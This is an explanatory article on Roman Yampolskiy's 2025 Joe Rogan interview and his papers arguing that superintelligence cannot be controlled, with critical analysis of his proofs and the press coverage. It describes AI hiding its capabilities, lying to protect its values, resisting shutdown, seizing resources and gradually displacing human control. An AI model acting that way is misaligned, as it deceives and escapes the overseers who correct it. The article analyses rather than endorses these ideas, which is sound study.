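# Roman Yampolskiy's argument on the Joe Rogan Experience that superintelligence cannot be controlled

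## The episode and how it reached a mass audience

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will never be able to keep control of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in practically every domain. He made this argument on 3 July 2025 on episode #2345 of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the long interview podcast that the American comedian Joe Rogan has hosted since 2009.

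Rogan began by saying that what he hears about the dangers of AI depends on how much money the speaker has in it. People with AI companies tell him that life will get easier and cheaper. Yampolskiy answered that those same people are on record as expecting AI to kill everyone, and that their estimates are "insanely high", though lower than his own. Rogan gave Yampolskiy's number as 99.9. Yampolskiy replied, less than ninety seconds into the episode according to Speak's automatic transcript, *#2345*, "It's another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely. It's impossible."

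That reply treats the odds of everyone dying as a restatement of a claim about control, but someone could expect control to fail and still expect people to survive. Yampolskiy allowed for this twenty-odd minutes later, when he compared people who had lost control to animals enjoying themselves in a very good zoo. A weaker claim also underlies the one about control, that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence will be safe. Many people would accept that while expecting control to hold in practice.

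People who work on AI risk call a number like Rogan's a P(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Speak's software transcribed the term as "PDO levels". The exact event and time span vary from speaker to speaker, so two such estimates may not measure the same thing. The conversation also uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and alignment. AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. There is no agreed test for it, and Yampolskiy said on air that a computer scientist from the 1970s, shown the systems of 2025, would say that AGI had already arrived. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want.

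### From poker bots to AI safety

Yampolskiy, a native of Riga, came to the subject through computer security. He finished his doctorate at the University at Buffalo in 2008 with a thesis on intrusion detection that drew on behavioural biometrics, which identifies people by how they act instead of by a fingerprint or a face. The University of Louisville hired him that year, and he founded a cybersecurity lab there. He told Rogan that he had been working on security for online casinos, keeping out bots that play in a person's place. As the bots improved, he concluded that they would outcompete people at poker and then elsewhere online, and he has studied the problem in more capable systems ever since.

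Yampolskiy says he turned to AI safety in about 2012, optimistic that he could help solve the problem and secure the benefits of superintelligence for everyone. The date may be slightly late, since people often credit him with coining the phrase "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. His early proposals were typical of a security engineer. He promoted research on "boxing", or running an AI in a sealed environment with tight limits on what goes in and out. In 2018 he and Michaël Trazzi suggested building deliberate weaknesses into AI systems, for instance by barring a system from reading and changing its own source code.

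The optimism did not survive the research. Every part of the problem came to look unsolvable to him, "kinda like a fractal", as he put it to Rogan, with fresh unsolvable problems appearing wherever he looked more closely. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and in 2024 he published *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, whose title is more or less the conclusion. (The podcast's own description of the episode has "Unexplained" for the first adjective, which is a rather different complaint.)

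### The route through Lex Fridman

Yampolskiy had discussed superintelligence on podcasts before. Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), an interview with Spencer Greenberg from March of that year, discussed whether anyone could control a superintelligence. The appearance that mattered for Rogan was a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* opens with him saying that if people create general superintelligences, "I don't see a good outcome long-term for humanity." In that interview he gave a 99.9 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction within the next hundred years. Rogan repeated the figure a year later but left out the hundred-year timeframe.

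In the last minute of his episode, Rogan urged listeners to find the Fridman interview, said that it had scared him, and added "which is why we have this one." He had also picked up from it the argument that developers might make the next model or two safe but could not keep doing so for a century of further scaling.

The subject was on his mind before that. Swell AI's *Transcript for #1934*, from an earlier episode with Fridman as the guest, has Rogan demanding within the first half-minute to know what "your wacky coders" had done with ChatGPT, and saying how much it frightened him. In June 2025, a few weeks before Yampolskiy's visit, he spent roughly twelve minutes of episode #2331 on AI safety. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael_2358 (2025), in *Joe Rogan on AI Safety*, described him as astonished and appalled by a provision in the budget bill then before Congress that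 would have outlawed AI regulation for ten years. What surprised Michael_2358 was that Rogan did not connect the provision with venture capitalists who supported Donald Trump, such as Marc Andreessen, himself a recent guest on the show. (That Andreessen's circle was behind it was Michael_2358's guess.)

Rogan cited Andreessen as someone who regards talk of catastrophe as fear-mongering, and Yampolskiy replied that looking at the worst case is standard practice in computer science and cryptography. Rogan's mention of Andreessen was about as close as the episode came to a rebuttal from an expert. He said that he had tried hard to believe the optimists but that their case "doesn't resonate". He offered hopes of his own, including that a superintelligence might lack human greed and ego, but he rarely defended one for long. He was more persistent in resisting Yampolskiy's belief in the simulation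 hypothesis, the idea that the world we experience is a computation run by someone or something outside it.

### The running time and the audience

TheTVDB's *#2345* (2025) lists a running time of 134 minutes, which agrees with the transcript. AI risk fills about the first thirty-five minutes. The simulation hypothesis takes up most of the next half-hour, and after that the conversation covers IQ tests, life extension, the misery of fame, people who block roads, brain implants and men who propose marriage to chatbots. Rogan asked what anyone could do about AI risk only in the last ten minutes. Yampolskiy's answers, none of which came up in the first half-hour, included an agreement among the heads of the large labs to slow down, legal limits on computing power, and a cash prize for anyone who can show how to control a superintelligence.

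Rogan's YouTube channel had about 21 million subscribers and 6.6 billion views in November 2026. Episodes there regularly draw hundreds of thousands to millions of views, and Rogan's October 2024 interview with Trump passed 26 million views in a day. YouTube's counts exclude people who listen on Spotify or Apple Podcasts.

View counts don't show whether the Yampolskiy episode changed anyone's mind. The show can move people to act. Andrew Yang's presidential campaign averaged 62 donations a day in the month before his 2019 interview and about 2,150 a day in the month after. Cornell scholars Adam Szetela and Shiyu Ji found that sales of one Graham Hancock book rose 519 percent within a week of an appearance. But no comparable figure has turned up for Yampolskiy's book, which Rogan recommended on air, and no poll so far ties the episode to a shift in public opinion about AI.

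Yampolskiy had his own reason to distrust view counts. He told Rogan about a recent Russian-language podcast that had drawn perhaps half a million views, but he estimated that 95 percent of the comments were negative, including attacks on his beard and haircut. He attributed the reaction to the audience's lack of access to the most advanced AI models, which he said made everything he described seem like nonsense to them. He may be right, though the explanation is also convenient for him.

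Yampolskiy told Rogan that the large AI labs are running an experiment on eight billion people who have not consented, and who cannot consent because nobody understands what they would be agreeing to. He went on shows like Rogan's because he wanted those people at least to know about the experiment.

### What the press took from it

The written coverage concentrated on the early part of the conversation. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* led with the possibility that AI systems are already hiding what they can do. It then covered the opening exchange about extinction, the gradual surrender of decisions to machines, and Yampolskiy's comparison of humans to squirrels, who could not work out how to control people no matter how many acorns they had. It concluded that optimists and pessimists often agree that "we don't know what we're building".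 It did not mention the simulation hypothesis, which Rogan and Yampolskiy had discussed at length.

Noor Al-Sibai then covered the episode for the technology site Futurism in *Expert Says AI Systems May Be Hiding Their True Capabilities*, crediting Gizmodo with spotting it. She found the venue "somewhat surprising", describing Rogan as a "shock jock" whose podcast occasionally has on "legitimate experts alongside garden-variety reactionaries and quacks." Listeners get no signal about which kind of guest they are hearing, and Yampolskiy's half-hour on living in a simulation would not have helped them tell.

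Both articles overstated Yampolskiy's remarks about AI hiding its abilities. Rogan had said that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities. Yampolskiy answered that we would not know, and that "some people think" it is happening already. His next sentence, about systems being smarter than they let on, reads most naturally as a continuation of what those people think, but Al-Sibai presented it as something Yampolskiy was pointing out himself. About fifteen seconds earlier, Rogan had asked whether a sentient AI might be sowing confusion online for its own benefit. Yampolskiy said he did not think AI could yet do that kind of strategic planning, though he expected it to get there. Neither article included that answer.

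The versions also differ in smaller ways. Gizmodo quotes Yampolskiy as saying that AI leaders put the chance that humanity dies at "20 to 30 percent", while Speak's transcript gives just one figure, 30 percent. Al-Sibai's quotation matches Gizmodo's word for word, so it hardly counts as an independent check. The transcript also has plain errors, crediting that Russian podcast with half a million views and three million comments. All the versions agree on the central line, that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely.

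### After Rogan

Yampolskiy told Rogan that he had always been a "z list celebrity" and hoped the show would not change anything. He continued to draw media attention. In September 2025 news outlets carried his prediction that AI could leave 99 percent of workers without jobs by 2030. In January 2026 he spoke with the host Jack Neel on YouTube. A blog's summary of that conversation, *AI Risk Expert* (2026), puts the chance of extinction at 99.99 percent once superintelligence exists. Rogan gave a different figure, without that condition.

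Rogan kept returning to AI. He had suggested to Yampolskiy that the second coming of Jesus might really be the birth of a superintelligence, "a virgin birth at that". Yampolskiy responded by talking about a universe that goes through repeated big bangs, without addressing the theology. By December the idea had reached The Irish Times, where the column *You don’t think Jesus Christ could return as AI?* (2025) quotes Rogan asking what could be more virgin than a computer.

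In April 2026 Yampolskiy appeared on *Triggernometry*, the British interview show that Konstantin Kisin co-hosts. The Singju Post (2026), which published a transcript, introduced him as believing that humanity "has already lost the battle for control". If that is a fair summary, he had grown more pessimistic since the previous summer, when he told Rogan that while people are alive and still in control, "I think it's not too late." On both shows he recommended building narrow AI for particular problems, such as curing cancer, and leaving general superintelligence alone.

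*Don’t Build Gods*, another long interview, from The Great Simplification, asks whether AI companies would still be running unchecked if people knew that safe general superintelligence was "a mathematical impossibility". That claim is much stricter than the one most of Rogan's listeners probably took away, because a mathematical impossibility needs a proof. Yampolskiy says he has such proofs, and he told Rogan that he asks any optimist he debates to show him the mistakes in his papers.

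## Why Yampolskiy says superintelligence cannot be controlled

Yampolskiy did not take Rogan through any of his proofs. He gave an informal argument instead, in pieces, over about seven minutes of conversation. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a piece of software is secure and safe.
2. If a failure could kill everyone, nobody gets a second try. With a stolen credit card, the bank just sends a new one.
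3. A superintelligence therefore has to be perfectly safe, and so does the smarter system it goes on to build, and the one after that, forever. People also have to stay in a position to undo decisions they don't like.
4. Nobody claims to have a safety mechanism that would work at every level of intelligence.

Hence, he concludes, people cannot control superintelligence indefinitely.

Other researchers tend to accept the first step. In Speak's transcript, he complains that they call it common sense and tell him he has discovered nothing new. He thinks they miss its implications. Software engineers can tolerate imperfect programs because they can release them, see what breaks and patch it, but this only works if people survive the failures. This is a good point, and anyone who accepts the first step without concern needs to explain how we would get a second try.

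Step four describes the current state of the field, so it could go out of date. In September 2026 Yampolskiy told Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, that he still knew of no patent or paper that claims to have a mechanism for controlling superintelligence. Even if nobody has one now, someone could find one later, so he relies on further claims to argue that nobody ever will.

One is that developers no longer design AI systems. For the first fifty years of the field, he told Rogan, programmers wrote the decision rules themselves. Now they give a learning system all the data and computing power they can buy, "grow this alien plant" and spend months finding out what it can do. They still discover new abilities in old models. If nobody wrote the rules, nobody can check them against a design. (That describes current methods, of course, and methods change.)

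He also says spending improves AI capability much more reliably than it improves safety. A lab that adds data and computing power gets a better model, but a billion dollars does not produce "billion dollars worth of safety". He guessed that safety grows linearly with spending, or perhaps not at all. He had told Fridman that he could name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name equally important ones in safety.

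The remaining claim is that controlling superintelligence is a catch-22. Yampolskiy agreed with Rogan's suggestion that it would take a superintelligence to control a superintelligence, but people would have to build the first trustworthy one without that help. They could avoid this problem if aliens sent a friendly AI that they had reason to trust, because they could use it to build another.

### One mistake in a billion

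Yampolskiy gave Rogan a numerical example of why even a very low error rate is not good enough. If a system makes one mistake in every billion decisions, and makes a billion decisions a minute, he said, then "in ten minutes, you are screwed."

The arithmetic is correct. The system makes an average of one error a minute, or ten in ten minutes. If the errors are independent, the chance of no errors in ten minutes is e^-10, or about 0.005 percent.

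The example leaves out that most mistakes don't kill anybody. Fridman had pressed him on this a year earlier, saying that there is a big leap from a model doing something unintended to a model killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage is proportionate to what the system can do, so today's failures are small because today's systems are weak. That seems only partly right, because a surgeon could kill the patient at almost any point in an operation, yet most surgical slips do no lasting harm. The relevant number is the rate of fatal errors that nobody can correct.

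Even that rate would have to be extraordinarily low. The Lex Fridman Podcast transcript has a bigger version of the example, in which a system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10^18 decisions. For a 99 percent chance of no fatal error, the system could make at most about one such error per 3 × 10^20 decisions, and no realistic amount of testing could confirm a rate that low.

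However, the number of decisions may be the wrong measure of risk, because errors that share a cause are not independent. A system might make every decision safely if its goals are sound, or fail in the first week if they are bad.

### What "indefinitely" requires

A small risk that never goes away sounds as though it must catch up with people eventually. Whether it does depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk of catastrophe is p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second and so on, then the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… Here are three ways that a risk starting at 1 percent could develop:

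| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | After a million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 percent | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1 percent divided by the number of the year | 95% | 87% | 0 |
| Halves every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the bottom row, every year carries some risk, but people probably survive anyway. In general, the chance of surviving forever stays above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite total and none of them is 100 percent. In the middle row, control cannot last "indefinitely", just as Yampolskiy says, but it fails on a timescale that few people would worry about.

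So the argument also needs the premise that the risk does not fall fast enough. This is an empirical claim about future engineering that no theorem about software establishes.

Yampolskiy argues that superintelligence would keep improving, so each year's safety work would have to control a smarter system. He told Fridman that defenders could keep up for a while, but that the gap in intelligence would eventually become too wide, and that an attacker needs to find only one hole.

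But his catch-22 also suggests that the risk could drop steeply after the first trustworthy AI, if that AI would let people build more of them. Most of the danger would then lie in getting the first one right. He partly answered this on air, in another context, when he said that the first superintelligence would face the same control problem with its own successor. That may be true, but it might also foresee the problem and decide not to build one.

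### The 2020 paper

Yampolskiy made the formal version of the case five years before the episode. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) asks whether the control problem can be solved at all, which he thought researchers had assumed without checking. He collected more than thirty definitions of the problem and condensed them into his own: how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. This definition is not very formal, since it still relies on the ordinary English terms "safely" and "in control."

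He then considered only the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Cryptographers work this way too, because a defence that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against weaker ones. But a proof that the hardest case is unsolvable wouldn't show that easier cases are too. Yampolskiy left those for future work, and noted that people can fully check and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He expects that we will eventually face the hardest case as technology advances.

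To show what control might mean, he imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Under **explicit** control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under **implicit** control it uses some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder.
- Under **aligned** control it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under **delegated** control it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym, having decided that the passenger could do with a workout.

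His claim is that none of the four gives people both safety and control with 100 percent certainty.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false". A machine is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told, so it fails to follow orders either way. The paradox is sound, but it applies equally to a soldier or a very simple robot, so it shows nothing specific to superintelligence. It rules out only perfect obedience to every conceivable order. Safety doesn't require that, and Yampolskiy himself regards literal obedience as undesirable.

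Yampolskiy argues that delegated control fails for a different reason. He criticizes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that those improved people would not be us, so the AI would be serving a hypothetical later humanity, possibly against the wishes of the present one.

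Yampolskiy treats the remaining two types, implicit and aligned control, as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. Most engineers would want one of these two, but he dismisses both in a single paragraph. The paper also concedes that a system at a suitable balance point could "still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk", which might surprise readers who know his argument from the podcast.

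### Borrowed impossibility results

Most of the paper surveys things from thirteen other disciplines, ranging from control theory to astronomy, that have been shown or are suspected to be impossible. The argument is that if controlling AI requires solving a smaller problem that has no solution, then AI cannot be controlled.

One example is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem in cybernetics that any regulator that is both maximally successful and maximally simple must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy says people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. Another is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can turn everyone's rankings into a single social ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. That looks like a problem for aligning an AI with the values of all humanity.

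The argument is weakest in its claim that safe control requires exactly what each borrowed result rules out. Countries hold elections despite Arrow's theorem because they can function with an imperfect voting system. Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns the best possible regulator, but an adequate one might be enough. The claim needs support for each result, and Yampolskiy mostly presents quotations instead. He admits that the format forced him to "cherry-pick quotes".

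Yampolskiy gives one proof of his own, that people can't accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But safety may not require predicting each decision. As he told Rogan, we can know that a chess program will beat us without knowing its moves. We might similarly be able to foresee that certain outcomes won't happen.

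He later catalogued such results with Mario Brcic in a survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). Yampolskiy told Fridman that it covers about fifty results "which may or may not be relevant to this problem", which is a fair description and a much more modest one than "proofs". He also said that the field lacks the people to find out which ones are relevant.

### Rice's theorem and formal verification

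The most relevant result on his list is probably Rice's theorem, from 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof that a perfect harm-checker cannot exist. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish running. Suppose someone had a perfect harm-checker. They could take any program X and write a new program that runs X in isolation and then, if X finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful only if X finishes, so they could use the harm-checker to find out whether any program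 finishes, which Turing showed is impossible.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies the same kind of reasoning to confining an AI, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that its result also holds only for arbitrary programs.

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. It rules out one checker that works on all of them, but it does not prevent proofs that a particular program has a particular property, and engineers can write programs that make such proofs easier. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that we would be "toast" if we had to control a machine that arrived from outer space as a black box, but that luckily this isn't the task.

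Yampolskiy concedes that this is right in theory, but says that in practice we will probably face an arbitrary AI anyway. He estimates that about 1 percent of researchers care about safety, because a big machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. If those researchers are ten times as productive as the others, they have about a 9 percent chance of building the first AGI, which leaves a 91 percent chance that it will be an AI nobody designed with safety in mind. The estimate depends on a headcount at conferences. The argument also changes the meaning of "arbitrary". A carelessly built program is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving things about it, though doing so might be very hard.

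In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a different conclusion from the same theorem. They argue that because nobody can test an arbitrary model for alignment, developers should build alignment into the architecture from the start, along with a guarantee that the system always halts after a finite number of steps. The halting requirement is clever because the proof above depends on programs that might run forever, but a program can still do a great deal of harm before it halts.

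For years, engineers have been proving things about particular programs, such as that a program can never crash with a memory error. Specialists spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the kernel (the innermost part) of an operating system. With AI, such proofs now take much less work.

Yampolskiy doesn't object to proofs like these. He proposed formal verification for AI himself in 2011, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it works for small, deterministic programs. He doubts that it works beyond those. A self-improving system can rewrite its verified code or store part of it elsewhere, and the software that does the checking also needs to be checked. A proof also needs a precise statement of what it is supposed to prove, such as "no memory errors", and nobody has written down "safe for humanity" in a form that a computer could check. Yampolskiy asked on the podcast how he could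 prove anything about the physical world when he couldn't even tell whether Fridman was happy or sad.

This is a much better objection than Rice's theorem. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove it, because the difficulty is knowing what to prove. We could still prove that a system meets a partial specification, such as never sending data outside a certain network. Such proofs would not add up to safety for humanity, but they might lower the yearly risk. The "indefinitely" argument doesn't establish how far they could lower it.

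### From "not guaranteed" to "certain to fail"

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody will ever be able to guarantee control of a superintelligence, control won't necessarily fail. Many bridges stand for a century, though nobody could have guaranteed that any particular one would.

In the paper, Yampolskiy moves from claiming that advanced AI cannot be controlled completely to claiming that it cannot be controlled safely. He writes in the abstract that people cannot "fully" control advanced AI, and early on that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence. By the conclusion, he writes that a safe design for superintelligence "doesn't exist". His arguments against certainty and complete control are quite good, but his case against control that is good enough is much weaker. He would reply that no imperfect control is good enough when human extinction is at stake. But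 that is a view about how much risk people should accept, and it leaves open how likely failure is.

The paper quotes a warning from Yudkowsky, who is no optimist himself, that people should study a challenge in the best available detail before they call it impossible. The claim that friendly AI is impossible covers every possible design for a mind, including those nobody has thought of yet, so one counterexample would disprove it. Yudkowsky also points out that "impossible" can mean either that someone has a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the first, but much of his argument is the second, supported by many citations.

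Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky disagree more about the source of the danger than about the danger itself. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failing. On that view, the danger comes from a shortage of time and second chances, but Yampolskiy thinks more time would help only by delaying superintelligence.

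In his favourite comparison, Yampolskiy told Rogan that safety researchers are like people who try to build a perpetual motion machine by making better batteries and thicker wires. He is assuming that control is impossible, which is what he needs to show. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because of the laws of thermodynamics, which they have tested extensively, but there is no comparable law about intelligence and control. The closest he comes is what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, which says that every security system eventually fails, and "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No observation could count against this thesis, because a system that has not failed yet could still fail later.

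### The challenge and the prize

Yampolskiy told Rogan that his work gets good reviews but no engagement, and that nobody has published anything saying he is wrong. He has challenged the field to produce a proof, a patent or a paper in *Nature* showing that the problem can be solved. "Prove me wrong," he said. Melo and colleagues have published something fairly close to a reply. They accept the undecidability result and still propose an approach to the problem, but they don't show that anyone could build a superintelligence that way.

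In the paper he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the problem is solvable. It is reasonable to require a lab that wants to build a superintelligence to show that it can control the system. But placing the burden there doesn't settle whether control is possible. If neither side has a proof, the answer is unknown, and Yampolskiy needs a proof to claim that control is impossible just as much as his opponents need one to claim that it is possible.

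Yampolskiy modelled the prize he proposed to Rogan on Bitcoin, where anyone who can break the system could take about a trillion dollars. He concludes that Bitcoin is secure because nobody has done so. That is good evidence of security, but it isn't a guarantee, which is what he demands for AI. He admitted that the prize would also be much harder to award, because a Bitcoin thief would have the money as proof, but nobody can test a control mechanism on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. He suggested relying on publication in a top journal, peer review and the judgement of about thirty leading experts, although a year earlier he had described peer review to Fridman as finding two people who say, "Ah, whatever, publish it."

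## The loss of control he describes, and his case that we live in a simulation

Yampolskiy's account of how people lose control begins with companies and countries that feel they cannot stop developing AI. Rogan had raised the worry about China and Russia, that each side must build the technology because it would be worse if only the enemy had it. Yampolskiy called this a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

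Companies face similar pressure from investors. If one chief executive declared the research too dangerous, Yampolskiy said, the investors would pull their money or find a replacement, and the company would carry on. He said that he too would probably accept if a lab offered him $100 million to be its safety director, even though he would think it the wrong decision.

He also thinks the players have misunderstood the game. They assume that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. If nobody can, it hardly matters whether the builder is American or Chinese. Some made-up payoffs show how much depends on that assumption:

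| What happens | Your payoff if builders keep control | Your payoff if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides stop | 3 | 3 |
| Only you build | 4 | 0 |
| Only your rival builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides build | 1 | 0 |

If builders keep control, building scores higher whether your rival stops (4 against 3) or builds (1 against 0). If nobody can keep control, building never scores higher, and stopping scores higher as long as your rival stops too. So on Yampolskiy's view, the race is driven largely by the false belief that builders can keep control, and correcting that belief would remove much of the reason to race, but not all of it. He accepts that weaker AI brings military advantages, such as better control of drones, so each side still has a reason to get as close to superintelligence as it dares, though nobody knows where the line is.

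### Surrender without a vote

As the race continues, people come to rely on the AI systems it produces. Yampolskiy told Rogan that a system smart enough to hide its abilities wouldn't have to turn on anyone quickly. It could become steadily more useful until people had surrendered control "without ever voting on it". He gave GPS as an everyday example of this reliance, saying he can't find his way home without it. People still make some of the decisions now, he said, but as the systems improve, a person becomes "a kind of biological bottleneck", in Gizmodo's version of the quotation, and the system ends up shutting people out.

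People could lose control even without the deception. A company that lets its AI make decisions might outpace one that waits for a manager to approve everything, and the managers would lose their say without any machine having planned it. The system doesn't have to be conscious either. Yampolskiy told Rogan that sentience is a separate issue, and that safety researchers worry about what a system can do.

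This is probably the most believable part of the scenario. It also leaves the most room to change course, because someone who gets lost without GPS can still buy a map. The danger he has in mind comes when people want to take back their decisions and the system can prevent it.

### Squirrels, chess and ants

Rogan asked how AI could destroy the human race. Yampolskiy mentioned synthetic biology, nanotechnology and computer viruses that break into nuclear facilities, but said these were only how *he* would kill everyone. A system thousands of times smarter would find something new, he said, and he couldn't predict it because he isn't that smart.

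On Rogan's show, Yampolskiy compared people to squirrels to illustrate the gap in ability between people and superintelligence, which no number of acorns would close. He used squirrels to make a slightly different point on the Lex Fridman Podcast, after Fridman argued that there are only so many ways to kill everybody, so people could think them through and defend against them. Yampolskiy answered that squirrels plotting against humans would also have a list of methods, but none of the methods humans would use would be on it.

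The chess comparison is about prediction, since you expect to lose but can't foresee the moves. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers knew it would try to win but not which moves it would play. He argues only that people can't predict specific actions precisely and consistently, and allows that they might still do better than chance.

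His refusal to name a mechanism follows from this premise. Any plan he described would be a human plan, so showing how to block it wouldn't prove much. A beginner is right to expect to lose to a grandmaster, even without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. But the refusal also makes the scenario very hard to test. Nobody can check whether an unnamed method would work, what equipment it would need or how much warning people would get, and even defences against every known method wouldn't count against his argument.

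The chess comparison also doesn't show that we should expect extinction. The beginner can predict defeat because he knows the grandmaster wants to win. If we don't know a superintelligence's goals, its unpredictability only gives us reason to be unsure what will happen. In the same paper, Yampolskiy quotes several people who think we could foresee quite a lot, for instance by ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid or by inspecting a system's design. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that people can still aim for safer AI, because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

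His argument for disaster also requires a reason to think that the system would pursue a goal that harms us, and he offers an analogy with ants. If you decide to build a house on land with an ant colony, you destroy the colony because you need the land, not because you hate the ants. Similarly, a superintelligence might heat the planet, cool it for its servers, or turn it into fuel.

He told Rogan that a superintelligence would also have reason to restrict what people can do because they might try to switch it off or build a rival AI. All of these motives reflect instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things along the way. A final goal can be as arbitrary as collecting stamps, he said, but resources, self-protection and control help with almost any goal. In the 2019 paper, he suggests that all such drives reduce to one, the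 drive to become the most intelligent agent possible.

Rogan objected that people without power would be no threat, and that there is plenty of solar energy for everyone. Yampolskiy conceded that this could happen. Instrumental convergence doesn't rule it out, because it concerns what is useful to an agent, not how much the agent will take. More money is useful to a stamp collector, for example, but few collectors need all the money in the world.

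Yampolskiy doubts that developers could make a superintelligence considerate by training it on human values. Game-playing systems first learned from human games, then improved by discarding them and playing against themselves. He expects the same to happen with general knowledge, so that "whatever bias we manage to program into it" will disappear. He seems to confuse strategies with goals. Self-play replaced human strategies for winning but didn't change the goal, which programmers had set. Elsewhere in the episode, he said that AI systems will lie and cheat to protect their existing values, which is worrying for other reasons but suggests that those values might survive.

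### Three levels of outcome

When Rogan asked what he sees when he is alone at night and worried, Yampolskiy listed three levels of risk.

The most immediate risk is what he calls **ikigai risk**, after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. He described ikigai to Fridman as work that pays, that you are good at and that society needs. If machines do everything better, people lose that even when somebody covers their living costs. He complained to Rogan that we always talk about unconditional basic income and never about "unconditional basic meaning". Fridman replied that people still hold chess tournaments long after computers overtook human players, and Yampolskiy agreed that this was an option.

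The next is **existential risk**, in which everyone dies. The last is **suffering risk**, in which the system keeps people alive but they would rather be dead. He illustrated this with an operation for severe childhood epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect half of the brain but leave it in place. He compared the disconnected half's condition to permanent solitary confinement, and said that something equivalent could happen to digital minds.

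Yampolskiy suggested that psychopaths or a doomsday cult might give an AI the goal of causing suffering. He acknowledged that they would have to control the AI first, and he doesn't think they could. He also mentioned a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who didn't help create it. The threat can only influence people who hear of it and believe it beforehand. Otherwise he appealed to unpredictability, saying that he was only looking at worst cases. Suffering risk therefore has the least support of the three, though he told Rogan that suffering is "the only thing that matters".

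Yampolskiy used the comfortable zoo, which isn't on this list, to distinguish losing control from coming to harm. Rogan suggested an outcome between the zoo and extinction, in which AI companions are so appealing that people stop having children. "It's already happening," Yampolskiy said. He added wireheading, or directly stimulating the brain's reward centres, which rats in experiments have preferred to everything else.

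Rogan's idea for survival was to merge with the machines through brain implants before they have no use for us. Yampolskiy asked what a person would contribute to a superintelligence. Rogan admitted that the person would disappear into it, and agreed when Yampolskiy asked whether that made merging "extinction with extra steps". Yampolskiy would still probably wear a headset that gave him perfect recall, but he worries that a hacker with direct access to a brain could reach its pain centres.

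### What he thinks could still prevent it

Yampolskiy believes that nobody could control a superintelligence once it exists, so he mostly proposes ways to stop anyone from building one. "The only way to win this game is not to play it," he told Fridman.

He puts some hope in the selfishness of the people who lead the big labs. They are mostly young and very rich, and without superintelligence they can expect to spend another forty years as billionaires, which an agreement not to build it would protect. This fits his view of the race, because anyone who believes that nobody can control superintelligence has little to gain by building it first.

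He made a similar case about China. He said its leaders tend to be scientists and engineers who understand the technology, and that Chinese and American scientists already talk to each other about the danger. In his view, China has to compete if it thinks the United States wants superintelligence for military advantage, but it can slow down too if Americans convince it otherwise. He didn't explain how either country would check that the other had kept its word.

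Legal limits on computing power would slow development directly. He also welcomes laws that would slow it indirectly, by moving money "from compute to lawyers". Individuals can educate themselves and contact politicians. He is less sure about protesters who block roads, because he doesn't like them much and suspects other people don't either.

Rogan asked whether fear of mutual destruction could restrain countries as it has with nuclear weapons. Yampolskiy replied that in a way it could, but that a nuclear weapon is a tool that a human must decide to use, and others can profile, blackmail or kill that human. He said a superintelligence would make its own decisions.

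He supports narrow AI tools "100%" as the alternative to superintelligence, but it is hard to tell where a narrow tool ends. Yampolskiy agreed when Rogan called the memory headset a slippery slope.

### A billion copies of the interview

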